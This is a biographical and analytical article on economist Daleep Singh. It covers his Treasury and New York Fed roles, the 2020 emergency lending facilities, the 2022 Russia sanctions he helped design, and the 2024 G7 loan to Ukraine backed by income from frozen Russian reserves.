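# Daleep Singh: a career in finance, central banking and the White House

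## From Goldman Sachs to the Treasury and the New York Fed, 2003 to 2021

Daleep Singh is an American economist who has moved between financial markets and public office for two decades. He traded bonds and currencies at Goldman Sachs, held several posts at the US Treasury under President Obama, and in 2020 ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Markets Group, which carries out monetary policy in financial markets and runs emergency lending. He served twice under President Biden as Deputy National Security Advisor for International Economics, where he coordinated White House policy on issues involving both economics and national security and helped design the 2022 sanctions on Russia. He has since returned to PGIM, Prudential Financial's asset management business.

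| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| 2003 to 2011 | Trader, almost entirely at Goldman Sachs |
| 2011 to about 2013 | US Treasury: Markets Room, which he came to direct |
| About 2013 to early 2016 | US Treasury: Deputy Assistant Secretary for Europe and Eurasia |
| February 2016 to January 2017 | US Treasury: Acting Assistant Secretary for Financial Markets |
| 2017 to 2019 | SPX Capital: senior partner and chief US economist |
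| February 2020 to February 2021 | New York Fed: executive vice president and head of the Markets Group |
| February 2021 to June 2022 | White House: Deputy National Security Advisor for International Economics |
| June 2022 to early 2024 | PGIM: chief global economist |
| February or March 2024 to January 2025 | White House: the same post again |
| Since April 2025 | PGIM: vice chair and chief global economist |

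Published biographies disagree on a few of these entries. In Singh and Kelly's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2022), Singh told Steven Kelly of the Yale Program on Financial Stability that he had spent about eight years on trading floors, nearly all of it at Goldman. That leaves room for a short spell elsewhere, and the Asian American Business Development Center's *Daleep Singh* (2025) names him as a founding partner of Element Capital, a hedge fund. Singh did not mention Element in the interview, and the New York Fed left it out when it announced his appointment, so the claim rests on one biography. That biography also calls him Assistant Secretary of the Treasury, but the Treasury called him Acting Assistant Secretary, the title for someone who does the job without Senate confirmation. Accounts of his 2024 return to the White House give either February or March.

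Singh studied economics and public policy at Duke University, then took an MBA at MIT and a master's in public administration at Harvard. At Goldman he first traded US interest rates and later emerging market bonds and currencies. He kept a trader's routine in his later jobs. Every morning, before talking to anyone or reading any news, he looked at the same screen of market numbers and guessed why they had moved.

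### The Treasury, 2011 to 2017

Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner wanted someone from the markets who could explain how investors were interpreting the department's decisions and how they might react to the next ones. Singh joined in 2011 to help build the Markets Room, which gave senior officials that analysis. Greece, Spain and Portugal were in debt crises, and investors had begun to doubt Italy. In 2013, bond yields jumped after the Fed signalled that it would slow its bond buying, an episode known as the "taper tantrum", and the trouble spread to most emerging economies.

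He then moved into policy as head of the Treasury's Europe office. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Singh helped design sanctions against Russia. He says nobody had tried this before on an economy so large and so connected to the rest of the world. In 2015, Greece nearly left the euro after the left-wing Syriza party won power. The New York Fed (2019) credited him with helping to shape the Treasury's response to both crises and to Puerto Rico's debt crisis, but did not describe his part in any of them. Singh has given a fuller account himself, but he too says little about particular decisions.

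His views on government debt are better documented. In 2016 he took over the office that manages federal borrowing, and in *Remarks by Acting Assistant Secretary for Financial Markets Daleep Singh*, a speech at Columbia University, he explained why the Treasury had been borrowing for longer terms. It had raised the average maturity of its debt from 48 months in 2008 to 69 months, so it had less to refinance in any one year and was less exposed to a sudden rise in interest rates. In exchange, it paid the higher rates that longer bonds usually carry. The Treasury had also enlarged its cash reserve, which had previously covered two days without access to markets and now covered five business days in most scenarios.

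That October he discussed liquidity in the Treasury bond market, meaning how easily people can buy or sell without moving the price. The New York Fed's *Conference on Treasury Market Structure, October 24, 2016* records that he distinguished "fleeting" liquidity from "stable" liquidity, which lets a market function even under stress. He wanted sturdier intermediaries, funding arrangements and trading infrastructure, and new rules for principal trading firms, which trade with their own money.

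After the 2016 election, Singh left for SPX Capital, a Brazilian asset manager. He returned to public service in February 2020, a few weeks before the Treasury market came under the kind of stress he had described.

### Dollars for foreign central banks

On his first day at the New York Fed, market contacts sent Singh congratulations and pictures of empty streets in Shanghai. By late February he was asking his staff how fast they could restart the lending programmes of 2008. In mid-March investors everywhere tried to turn what they owned into cash. Liquidity dried up even in Treasuries, as Singh (2020) told a group of New York bond professionals a month later in *Implementing the Fed's facilities*.

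Foreign central banks, which hold Treasuries as reserves, were among the sellers because banks and companies in their countries owed dollars that they could no longer easily borrow. Singh estimated that these central banks sold about $150 billion of Treasuries in March alone, adding to the supply in a market that already had too few buyers. The Fed had swap lines with 14 central banks, which let them exchange their own currencies for dollars, but many of the largest official holders of Treasuries, including China, had none.

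The Fed responded with the FIMA (foreign and international monetary authorities) repo facility, which it announced on 31 March and opened on 6 April. The Federal Reserve's *FIMA Repo Facility FAQs* (2020) describe how a central bank sells Treasuries to the Fed for dollars and agrees to buy them back the next day. It can renew the deal daily for as long as it needs the cash, and the bonds never reach the open market. The Fed charged a quarter of a percentage point more than it paid banks on their excess reserves. Private lenders charge less than that in calm markets, so users had a reason to leave once the strain passed.

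Singh's team approached about 30 central banks, and he recalled that almost all applied. He believed that the offer and the swap lines together covered well over 80 per cent of the Treasuries held by foreign official institutions. The Fed kept the names private so that signing up would not suggest trouble. The facility opened too late to stop the March sales, and at most it removed a reason for further ones.

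### How the emergency facilities worked

Lending against Treasuries carries almost no risk of loss. Lending to companies and cities does, and for that the Fed needed a different legal basis and somebody else's money. An emergency facility is a lending or asset-buying programme that the Fed sets up in a crisis under Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, with the Treasury's approval. The typical one for riskier credit took shape in four steps:

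1. Staff in New York worked out which market had seized up and drafted a term sheet of one or two pages with the Fed's Board in Washington. It set out who could borrow and on what terms. The Treasury had to agree to every word.
2. The Treasury put in equity, which would absorb the first losses if borrowers failed to repay.
3. The Fed created a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold the facility's assets, and lent it several dollars for each dollar of Treasury equity.
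4. The vehicle bought bonds or loans, generally on terms that a borrower with access to a healthy market would refuse.

The corporate bond programme was the first through which the Fed bought corporate debt. The Treasury committed $75 billion, which the Fed could use to support up to ten times as much in purchases, or $750 billion. One part of the programme would buy new bonds from companies that came to the Fed for money. The other bought existing bonds from investors, on the reasoning that the prices of those bonds determine what a company pays when it next borrows.

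Singh and his colleagues preferred a single vehicle, so that they could move the equity to whichever market needed it most. The Treasury refused because it wanted Congress to see which market each dollar was supporting.

The New York Fed managed seven of the nine facilities, and the Boston Fed managed the other two. The balances below, in billions of dollars, come from Singh's slides for *The Fed's Emergency Facilities* (2020).

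| Facility | What it financed | Managed from | Peak to 1 July 2020 | Peak in 2008-09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary Dealer Credit Facility | Dealers that trade directly with the Fed | New York | 33 | 148 |
| Commercial Paper Funding Facility | Short-term IOUs of companies and municipalities | New York | 4 | 350 |
| Primary Market Corporate Credit Facility | New corporate bonds | New York | 0 | none |
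| Secondary Market Corporate Credit Facility | Existing corporate bonds and bond funds | New York | 10 | none |
| Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility (TALF) | Securities backed by consumer and business loans | New York | 0.25 | 48 |
| Municipal Liquidity Facility | Short-term notes of states, cities and counties | New York | 1 | none |
| Paycheck Protection Program Liquidity Facility | Lenders in the small-business payroll scheme | New York (most of the lending) | 68 | none |
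| Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility | Banks buying assets from money market funds | Boston | 53 | 146 |
| Main Street Lending Program | Loans to small and mid-sized organisations | Boston | 0 | none |

### Large impact with low usage

The nine facilities could together lend more than $2.6 trillion, but on 1 July 2020 their balances were about $106 billion, roughly 4 per cent of that. In *The Fed's Emergency Facilities*, the speech that went with the slides, Singh (2020) argued that the low figure was a sign of success. Investors who know that the Fed stands ready to buy are more willing to buy first, so a believable promise can revive a market with little actual lending. He added that banks had entered this crisis in much better condition than in 2008.

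Markets had recovered, but it is harder to say how much the facilities contributed. Singh acknowledged that the improvement probably came from everything the Fed did in quick succession, including cutting interest rates to near zero and buying huge amounts of Treasuries and mortgage bonds.

Dates can help separate the causes. In October, Singh cited research by New York Fed economists in *The Federal Reserve's Corporate Credit Facilities* (2020). They estimated that credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay over the government, had gone about 90 per cent of the way back to normal within three months. Two-thirds of the improvement came on the days when the Fed announced the facilities, before it had bought any bonds. This is striking, but it is the New York Fed's research on its own programme. The Fed also announced several measures on each of those days, so the dates do not show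 which one investors were responding to.

Momin and Li (2020), writing from outside the Fed, compared bonds that the Fed could buy with bonds that it could not in *The Causal Effect of the Fed's Corporate Credit Facilities*. This is a better test because a cut in interest rates should help both. After the first announcement, on 23 March, bonds of eligible companies gained more, as one would expect if the programme itself mattered. After the Fed expanded it on 9 April, spreads on ineligible companies' bonds fell more. The backstop may by then have been helping companies outside it, or the day's other news may have lifted risky bonds in general. Momin and Li also note that most research had sorted bonds by their own ratings, although the Fed's rules used the company's rating, which is a reason to treat the earlier estimates with some care.

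Singh's claim of a large impact seems sound for corporate bonds, at least for the March announcement, though the exact size of the impact remains uncertain. By October the Fed held about $13 billion of corporate debt, less than 0.2 per cent of the market, and no company had used the half of the programme meant to buy new bonds. Companies had raised about $1.5 trillion from private investors, roughly double the previous year's pace.

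The claim is weaker for the Main Street lending program. Restaurants needed loans, not just the promise of support that can be enough to revive a bond market, so low usage may mean that the terms were bad. The Fed and the Treasury did not cut the minimum loan to $100,000 until the end of October. Singh had warned in July that borrowers might be staying away for fear of looking weak.

He also estimated that if the price of credit risk had stayed at its March peak, the middle forecast for US payrolls would have been about 1.8 million lower. That figure measures the value of calm credit markets, which is the same as the value of the facilities only if nothing else would have calmed those markets.

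### BlackRock's role

The New York Fed lacked the staff to do all this alone, and in March it hired BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, to run the corporate bond purchases. It negotiated the first contracts without competitive bids. BlackRock is also the largest issuer of exchange-traded funds (ETFs), baskets of securities that trade like shares. The programme bought bond ETFs first, so BlackRock was in a position to spend public money on its own products.

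Members of both parties objected. Three House Democrats demanded more oversight in April, according to *Reps. Pressley, García, Tlaib Call for Stricter Oversight over BlackRock Contracts* (2020), from the Office of Rep. Ayanna Pressley. In their letter, on the website of the Office of Rep. Chuy García, they asked for BlackRock's conflict-of-interest rules and for documents on how the programme would affect the company's ETFs. Republican senators worried that BlackRock's new climate policies might lead it to avoid energy companies, the Lincoln Daily News reported.

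Fed chair Jerome Powell replied to another Republican critic that the Fed had hired BlackRock quickly for its expertise and would put the contract out to bid later, Bloomberg reported. To address the most obvious conflict of interest, the contract had BlackRock credit back what it would have earned from its own funds, and the New York Fed paid it no fee on ETF purchases, according to InvestmentNews.

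Singh's part of the answer concerned procedure. The New York Fed published its vendor contracts, could cancel any of them at 30 days' notice, and planned to review each after 90 days. In *Creating Opportunity out of Crisis* (2020), Singh promised competitive bidding and more work for smaller firms and for those owned by minorities, women and veterans. The Fed added several smaller dealers that September, but the main contract moved slowly. The New York Fed's *Prequalification Process to Identify Bidders* (2021) shows that the bank was still collecting first-round forms for the investment manager's job in February 2021, after the programme had stopped buying.

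### The cut at the end of 2020

Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin ended the buying. Most of the Treasury's equity came from the CARES Act, the relief law of March 2020, which had set aside $454 billion for Fed facilities. The Treasury had committed $195 billion of this. On 19 November Mnuchin announced that the five facilities with CARES Act money would make no new loans after 31 December, and asked the Fed to return their unused money. He extended the other four by 90 days.

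Singh told Kelly that this was "an unnecessary and premature gamble", and his own figures show why he thought so. The cut left about $25 billion of equity, matching the loans already made. Leverage ran from 3-to-1 on the riskiest bonds to 15-to-1 on municipal notes, and he put the average at about 10-to-1:

- $195 billion of equity × 10 = $1.95 trillion of possible lending
- $25 billion of equity × 10 = $250 billion of possible lending

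If the next Treasury Secretary reopened the facilities, they would have about an eighth of their former capacity. That was a serious loss even though hardly anyone was borrowing, because the programme worked mainly by being too large for anyone to doubt. Singh also thought that waiting would have done very little harm. The virus was still spreading, and he wanted the backstops in place at least through the winter.

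Mnuchin defended his choice on legal grounds, telling senators on 1 December that it was "not an economic decision", according to the transcript in the Senate Banking Committee's *The Quarterly CARES Act Report to Congress* (2021). Under the Act, whose text he had negotiated himself, his authority to make new loans and investments ended on 31 December. He argued that if that date did not apply to the facilities, Congress had let him invest $500 billion forever. He also wanted the money for other uses. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Letter from Secretary Steven T. Mnuchin on the Status of Facilities* (2020), he counted $455 billion that Congress could now spend again, including $26 billion from a separate loan programme.

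Brookings' *What's next for the Treasury-Fed COVID-19 lending facilities?* (2020) disputed Mnuchin's reading of the deadline. It argued that the deadline applied to new Treasury commitments, while the Fed's power to lend came from a different law with no such deadline, so Mnuchin could have left the existing equity in place. The Fed wanted to keep the full set of facilities, and Banking Dive (2020) called its first response a swift rebuke. But the Act gave the Treasury Secretary sole authority over the money, and Powell (2020), in *Letter from Chair Powell to Secretary Mnuchin regarding emergency lending facilities*, agreed the next day to return it.

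Senator Pat Toomey, a Republican, answered the economic worry more directly, arguing that markets had not reacted badly when Mnuchin announced the end of the facilities. Only twelve days had passed and the facilities were still open, but credit markets did not seize up that winter either. Mnuchin and Powell had also pointed to a reserve, the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund, where Singh estimated that $60 to $70 billion was available. At 10-to-1 leverage, that could have supported another $600 to $700 billion in lending. Then Congress, in its year-end spending law, barred the Treasury from using the fund to recreate any of the CARES Act facilities except TALF. Singh's gamble therefore succeeded with a weaker backstop than Mnuchin had described in November.

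On 5 February 2021 the New York Fed (2021) announced that Singh was leaving for the White House. His colleagues had not yet decided what to do if the companies whose debt they held stopped paying. They could sell the debt quickly to protect the taxpayer, or keep it to avoid damaging a market they had just repaired.

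## The first White House term and the sanctions on Russia, 2021 to 2022

In his new job, Singh was a deputy at both the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, and the National Economic Council, which does the same for economic policy. The two White House staffs usually work separately. Singh's task was to get government departments to agree on a plan and to put it before Biden. He could not impose a sanction or block an export himself, because those powers belong to the president and to departments such as the Treasury and Commerce.

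In this job he was also Biden's sherpa for the G7 and the G20, according to the Atlantic Council's *Daleep Singh outlines five principles*. A sherpa prepares and negotiates a summit for a head of government. At the G7 summit in Cornwall, England, in June 2021, the leaders backed a global minimum tax on companies. They also announced Build Back Better World, a plan to finance infrastructure in developing countries as an alternative to China's Belt and Road Initiative.

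American officials toured Africa, Latin America and Asia to promote the plan. Singh told reporters on 18 February 2022 that Chinese loans often came with secrecy clauses and harsh collateral terms, and that the G7 would offer open contracts with higher labour and environmental standards. When a reporter asked why the launch was late, he promised a list of flagship projects "very soon", according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki, Deputy National Security Advisor* (2022). The G7 relaunched the scheme under a new name that June, after Singh had left.

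His duties also included a strategy for digital assets, The American Bazaar reported. On 9 March 2022, with Russia's invasion of Ukraine already under way, Biden signed an executive order directing agencies to study and report on the risks and benefits of cryptocurrencies and to research a digital dollar that the Fed would issue. The order set no new rules for the industry.

### A threat that did not deter

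Jake Sullivan, the National Security Advisor and Singh's superior, ran the preparations for sanctions. He spent months calling allies every day, Singh (2024) recalled in *Hollow Myths and Harsh Realities*. Singh had helped design the 2014 sanctions, and CBS News' *Economic shock and awe* describes how he turned that experience into a playbook and presented his plans to Biden.

At the 18 February briefing, Singh used the sanctions of 2014 as evidence. He said that package, though much weaker, was followed by record capital outflows, a fall of up to 50 per cent in the rouble, interest rates of 17 per cent and a recession. He did not mention that the price of oil, Russia's main export, had roughly halved in the second half of 2014, so the comparison made sanctions look more powerful than they had been.

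Four days later, after Putin ordered troops into two breakaway regions of Ukraine, the United States and its allies imposed a first round of sanctions. Singh said sanctions served to "deter and prevent" a large-scale invasion, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2022). The large-scale invasion began on 24 February. Biden then said no one had expected sanctions to prevent anything, and a reporter asked Singh to explain the change.

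Singh replied that using the whole package early might have given Putin an excuse to invade, and that Putin might have treated the sanctions as a loss he had already taken. Those are good reasons for waiting, but the reporter had asked whether the White House had expected the threat to work. On that, Singh said only that the White House had signalled "as clearly as we could" and that Putin had made the wrong choice, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2022) of that day.

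Critics start from the failure to deter the invasion. The Quincy Institute's *What Russia Sanctions Failure Says About the Future* (2024) notes that Biden had warned Putin by telephone on 30 December and again shortly before the invasion. Fortune (2022) reported that Biden's aides doubted sanctions would change Putin's behaviour, but also wanted a strong response to discourage China from invading Taiwan.

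There is some evidence that such threats can work. The economists Itskhoki and Ribakova (2024) think the 2014 measures probably helped persuade Russia not to advance farther that year, when it was unprepared for more sanctions. By 2022 Russia had built up large reserves. The West's strongest response was to freeze them, but this was hard to threaten openly because Russia could have moved the money first.

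### Banks and the rouble

The first round of sanctions fully blocked two state-owned banks, VEB and Promsvyazbank, and stopped the Russian government from raising new money in American and European markets. Germany halted Nord Stream 2, an $11 billion gas pipeline from Russia. On 24 February the United States sanctioned Russia's two largest banks, Sberbank and VTB, which held more than half of the Russian banking system's assets. It froze VTB's American assets and cut Sberbank's access to the US financial system. It did not impose a full freeze on Sberbank until 6 April, as Singh explained in NPR's *A look at whether the sanctions on Russia are actually working* (2022).

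Singh expected the damage to spread from the banks to the rest of the economy. A bank without access to dollars struggles to make foreign payments or borrow abroad. Investors and savers then try to get their money out by selling roubles, which weakens the currency and makes imports more expensive. The central bank has to raise interest rates to stop the slide, and higher rates reduce investment and growth.

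The last step in Singh's argument was the political claim that even an autocrat has to care about living standards. He asked on NPR whether Putin really wanted empty shelves and debit cards that did not work. This argument was hard to reconcile with his promise to avoid "even the perception" of targeting ordinary Russians, because inflation and lower purchasing power hurt ordinary people first, and his theory depended on Putin fearing their reaction. Singh admitted at the podium that it was "a very raw deal for the Russian people".

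Singh also wanted to show Russians that their elite was robbing them. He told Coda Story that this was the purpose of seizing yachts and luxury flats, because the West had failed to persuade the Russian public in 2014.

Cutting Russia off from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment instructions, was as much a European decision as an American one, because SWIFT is based in Belgium and must follow EU rules. On 18 February 2022 Singh said that a cut-off would probably not be in the first package of sanctions, since other measures could do severe damage with fewer side effects. A week later a reporter noted that Italy and Germany had said they would not veto a cut-off, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki, February 25, 2022* (2022). The next day the allies agreed to remove selected Russian banks from SWIFT.

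### Freezing the central bank's reserves

Russia's central bank held more than $630 billion in reserves, which it could sell to buy roubles and support the currency in a run. But about half was in dollars, euros and pounds, and Western governments could order their banks to block those accounts. Russia would still own the frozen money but could not use it.

Singh pushed to freeze the Russian central bank's reserves the day after the invasion, according to CNAS's *How America Wasted Its Most Powerful Economic Weapon* (2025). Biden had promised the most severe sanctions ever, and Singh thought only a freeze would fulfill that promise. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen feared that other countries would stop keeping their reserves in dollars. Singh's European counterparts assured him that their governments would follow if Washington acted. Yellen remained hard to convince until Mario Draghi, the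 Italian prime minister and an old colleague from central banking, called her. The United States agreed within hours.

At 5 p.m. in Washington on Saturday 26 February, less than three days after the invasion began, the allies announced that they would freeze the Russian central bank's reserves. The US Treasury banned transactions with the bank on Monday 28 February. The freeze covered about $300 billion, most of it held in Europe, so the United States could have achieved little alone.

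Accounts differ on how carefully officials had prepared the sanctions. The Japan Times (2023) describes a plan whose designers expected the shock to stop the war or at least severely hamper it. CNAS, a Washington think tank where Singh had been a fellow, says that neither American nor European officials had ever examined such a drastic step in depth. Both accounts could be true if a small group had worked on the idea without showing it to many others. Either way, the Treasury seems to have had very little time to weigh the risk to the dollar.

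Singh's reputation as the architect of the sanctions is fair if it means that he assembled the package and argued for its boldest part. The Treasury wrote and enforced the financial sanctions, and Singh referred reporters to it when they asked what share of business the exemptions covered. He has given much of the credit for Europe's resolve to President Zelensky, who told European leaders on the first night of the invasion that they might not see him alive again.

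### Chips and other technology

The export controls worked more slowly. The Commerce Department issued them on 24 February, and Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Friday Policy Wine Down* (2022) lists them among the department's actions that week. They restricted sales of advanced chips and other sensitive technology to Russia, including some goods that foreign factories made with American tools or software. Singh said the United States and its partners would cut off more than half of Russia's high-tech imports. He expected this to weaken Russia's armed forces over time and to stop Putin from building up industries, such as aerospace, that could replace oil and gas.

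On 18 February 2022, a reporter asked Singh whether Russia could get the same things from China. He said it could not, because the West designed and produced nearly all of the most important technologies, including AI, semiconductors and robotics. But China could still pass on chips it had not designed. In 2023, 90 per cent of the chips and microelectronics that Russia imported came through China, according to State Department figures that Singh cited in 2024.

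The controls still had an effect. Singh reported that Russia's imports of key components had fallen by a third since the invasion, although its defence spending had nearly tripled. Suppliers were charging perhaps 60 per cent extra for sanctioned goods, and nearly 40 per cent of the older types of chip that China supplied were defective. Singh was defending his own policy with these figures, but he also said that the share of Russian weapons with American or allied parts was "alarmingly and unacceptably high", and that the Commerce Department unit in charge of the controls had received almost no extra money since the war began.

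Others thought Washington had been too timid in enforcing the sanctions. The Insider published the argument that sanctioning a single Chinese bank could scare all the others away from doing business with Russia.

### Why energy was spared

Singh avoided sanctioning energy at first because Russia was the world's second-largest producer of both crude oil and natural gas. Western countries had a clear advantage in finance and technology, but in energy each side depended on the other. If sanctions removed Russian oil from a tight market, the price might rise so much that Russia earned more from selling less, while drivers in America and Europe paid more for fuel. The February sanctions therefore exempted energy payments for a limited time.

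On 8 March Biden banned imports of Russian oil, gas and coal. A ban was easier for the United States, which produces plenty of all three, than for Europe. When Singh spoke to NPR a month later, Europe was still paying Russia about $1 billion a day for oil and gas. He answered "Without question" when asked whether sanctions could work without covering energy.

That answer looks worse in hindsight, because energy prices rose sharply in 2022 and Russia ran record trade surpluses that helped support the rouble. Singh later blamed Putin for using energy as a weapon. It is hard to say how much an embargo on Russian energy would have helped, since Europe was not ready to join one and an embargo without Europe might have raised prices further. The allies tried to solve the problem with the oil price cap at the end of the year.

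### His forecasts and the results

In the first weeks, events seemed to prove Singh right. The rouble plunged, Moscow's stock exchange closed and people queued to withdraw cash. The Japan Times reported that some of Biden's aides briefly worried they had gone too far. On 5 March Singh gave ABC News his forecast in *'Russian economy is set for a free fall'* (2022), and later that month he said Russia was heading quickly towards the Soviet living standards of the 1980s.

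| Singh's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Record capital outflows, a weaker rouble and higher inflation within a month (24 February, White House) | The rouble lost up to half its value and inflation doubled to nearly 18 per cent, but by early April the rouble was back at about its pre-invasion rate |
| An economy half its former size, on "the best projections" (March, CBS News) | GDP fell by 2.5 per cent in 2022, on the Russian central bank's early estimate |
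| A double-digit fall in GDP in 2022, wiping out 15 years of gains (7 April, NPR) | As above |
| No replacement for Western technology from anywhere, including China (18 February, White House) | 90 per cent of imported chips came through China in 2023 |

Others also expected a collapse. The economist Aslund (2022) wrote in March that GDP would probably fall by at least 10 per cent, and cited predictions that the rouble would fall to 200 to the dollar by the end of the year, though by the end of June it was trading at about 52. But a halving of the economy went far beyond the usual forecasts. Converting Russian output into dollars at the collapsed exchange rate makes that figure easier to reach, but Singh did not say he was doing so.

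The Russian central bank raised its interest rate to 20 per cent, and the government restricted how much money could leave the country. Export earnings kept coming in while imports collapsed, so demand for dollars fell. Government spending on the war then supported output. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement by Daleep Singh* (2023), Singh admitted that the damage to Russia's GDP was smaller than he had expected.

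Official Russian figures now show an even milder recession in 2022, of 1 to 1.5 per cent, followed by growth of about 4 per cent in both 2023 and 2024. In *The Economics of Sanctions*, Itskhoki and Ribakova call the sanctions' impact on the economy mixed.

Defenders of the sanctions reply that GDP overstates the health of a wartime economy, because it counts weapons that are soon destroyed. At the opening of a conference on the sanctions, Brookings (2024) estimated that the economy was 5 per cent below its predicted pre-invasion path, and said that only unsustainable military production had kept it from collapsing. In the same month, Singh said that Russia had used up nearly half of the liquid part of its national savings fund, and predicted that high inflation and interest rates would stifle growth. Growth slowed to about 1 per cent in 2025, but heavy war spending had done much to raise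 inflation and interest rates, so the slowdown cannot be attributed to sanctions alone.

Singh also argues that success should be measured against the next best alternative, not against the path Russia was on before the invasion. That seems the right test, and by that measure the sanctions probably raised the cost of the war. But they fell well short of what he promised in spring 2022, when he told NPR he was betting that Putin would recognise a strategic failure.

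### The risk to the dollar

Yellen's worry became one of the main arguments against the freeze. If Washington can block a large country's savings, other governments have a reason to keep theirs elsewhere. Responsible Statecraft (2023) called the freeze a "mammoth heist" and argued that it was speeding up a move away from the dollar, citing Saudi oil sales in Chinese currency. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, made a similar case to India in April 2022, saying he did not want to depend on a system "whose owners can steal money from us" (The Wire, *As Russia Looks to Bypass Sanctions*).

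The best reply is that worried governments have few other currencies to turn to. The issuers of the dollar, euro, pound and yen acted together, so moving from one to another offers little protection. Singh had pointed out before the invasion that the Chinese currency's share of reserves and payments was in the low single digits. The dollar's share of the reserves that central banks disclose was about 59 per cent at the end of 2021 and about 58 per cent three years later.

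Countries have changed how they pay each other more than how they save. In January 2025 Singh told the Atlantic Council that China's cross-border payment system, though still small, was already handling a significant part of Russia's purchases of goods with military uses. He accepted that countries would hedge against the United States if they thought its sanctions were arbitrary. So far the freeze seems to have done little harm to the dollar as a store of value, but it has given countries that expect trouble with Washington a strong reason to build ways to pay without the dollar.

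### The warning in Delhi

India had not joined the sanctions, and its refiners were buying Russian oil at a discount. Singh visited Delhi on 31 March 2022, the same day as the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, and the British foreign secretary, Liz Truss. The Quint reported that Singh said he came "in a spirit of friendship", but that there would be "consequences to countries that actively attempt to circumvent or backfill the sanctions".

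Singh objected mainly to new payment systems. He did not want countries to build "mechanisms that prop up the ruble" and undermine the dollar-based system, according to the Malay Mail (2022). He also argued that Russia was becoming China's junior partner and would not come to India's defence if Chinese troops crossed the disputed border again. He was more careful about oil, saying that India's existing purchases broke no American sanctions but that Washington would not like to see a "rapid" increase, according to Oneindia's *US warns India against increasing oil imports from Russia*.

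India was not persuaded. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told Truss that Europe was still buying Russian fuel. The next day the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, said India had already bought three or four days' supply of Russian oil and would continue. "I would put my country's national interest and energy security first," she said, according to The Hindu's *India has already started buying Russian oil*.

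Singh's message had annoyed Delhi, according to The Wire's *US to Continue Consultations With India on Destabilising Effects of Ukraine War*, and the White House softened it. Press secretary Jen Psaki said she "wouldn't characterise it as a warning", NDTV reported. On 11 April, after Biden had spoken to Prime Minister Narendra Modi, she described the president's message as consistent with Singh's (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki, April 11, 2022*). India retorted that it bought less from Russia in a month than Europe did in an afternoon, DW's *Biden urges Modi not to buy more Russian oil* reported.

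That soon stopped being true. India's petroleum minister told parliament that Russia had supplied 0.2 per cent of the country's crude oil needs between April and December 2021 (S&P Global, 2022). By April 2023 India was importing 1.8 million barrels of Russian crude a day (S&P Global, 2023), more than a third of the 5 million that the minister had said the country needed.

Jaishankar has since said that the United States "specifically asked India to buy Russian oil" in 2022 to steady world markets, according to The Tribune's *US asked India to buy Russian oil in 2022*. That contradicts what Singh said in Delhi, but it is consistent with the later oil price cap, which depended on Russian oil still reaching buyers outside the coalition.

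Singh left the White House soon after the trip. *U.S.'s Russia sanctions architect Singh departs as Ukraine war drags on* (Shalal, 2022) dates his departure to April, while Singh has said he left in the summer. PGIM Fixed Income, Prudential's bond business, announced his appointment on 21 June. Mike Pyle, a former BlackRock strategist, replaced him as sherpa for the G7 summit in Germany the following week, where the leaders agreed to explore capping the price of Russian oil.

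## The second White House term, 2024 to 2025: the Ukraine loan, oil sanctions and rules for economic statecraft

When Singh returned to the White House in early 2024, the allies had kept Russia's reserves frozen for two years and Ukraine was running short of money. He wanted to use the reserves to help pay for Ukraine's defence. In May he said at Brookings that this would send "an unambiguous signal that we will not fatigue", according to Axios' *What a Biden 2.0 economic warfare playbook might look like*.

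### Borrowing against frozen money

The simplest plan was to confiscate the reserves and give them to Ukraine. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that let the president do this with Russian state assets held in the United States. But most of the money was in Europe, where governments doubted that they could legally take another country's central bank reserves and feared that doing so would drive foreign savings out of the euro. Officials also worried that Russia might retaliate against Western property. Singh needed a plan that was lawful in every G7 country.

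At the G7 summit in Apulia, Italy, that June, the United States proposed using only the income from the reserves. Singh set out the plan in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Call on the G7's Extraordinary Revenue Acceleration Loans Effort* (2024). It works like this:

1. A custodian in Belgium holds much of the frozen money. It cannot pay anything out to Russia, so cash builds up, and the custodian earns interest on it.
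2. Under European law, Singh said, this interest belongs to the custodian and not to Russia.
3. G7 governments lend Ukraine $50 billion now, and the interest repays them over the following years.
4. The reserves themselves stay frozen, and Russia still owns them.

Singh therefore did not regard the plan as a seizure of Russian assets. On the same call, he said it would make Putin pay for the damage in Ukraine. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because if the interest was never Russia's, the loan took nothing more from Russia than the freeze already had. It redirected a windfall that would otherwise have gone to the custodian.

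The United States and the EU each agreed to lend Ukraine about $20 billion, leaving Britain, Canada and Japan to lend about $10 billion. Payments could start as early as December, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders agree to deliver $50 billion in loans to Ukraine* (2024). Singh hoped to give half the American share as military aid, but Congress would have had to change the law first. That December the Treasury paid the full $20 billion into a World Bank fund for Ukraine's economic needs.

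How long repayment takes depends on what the reserves earn. Singh put them at more than $300 billion, while VOA, the US government's broadcaster, put them at about $260 billion. On the lower figure, the sums are:

| Net return per year | Income per year | Time to repay $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | $2.6 billion | about 19 years |
| 2 per cent | $5.2 billion | just under 10 years |
| 3 per cent | $7.8 billion | just over 6 years |

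These returns are illustrative, and the calculations leave out interest on the loans. They also count all the frozen money, although only the part held in the EU repays the lenders, so repayment would take longer at any given return than the table shows.

The freeze therefore had to last for years, but EU sanctions lapsed every six months unless all 27 members renewed them. Washington asked the EU for a longer renewal period, but one leader refused. Singh did not name him on stage in September 2024, but Lenain (2024) identified him as Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister, in *We are going to get to the finish line on Russia's reserves*.

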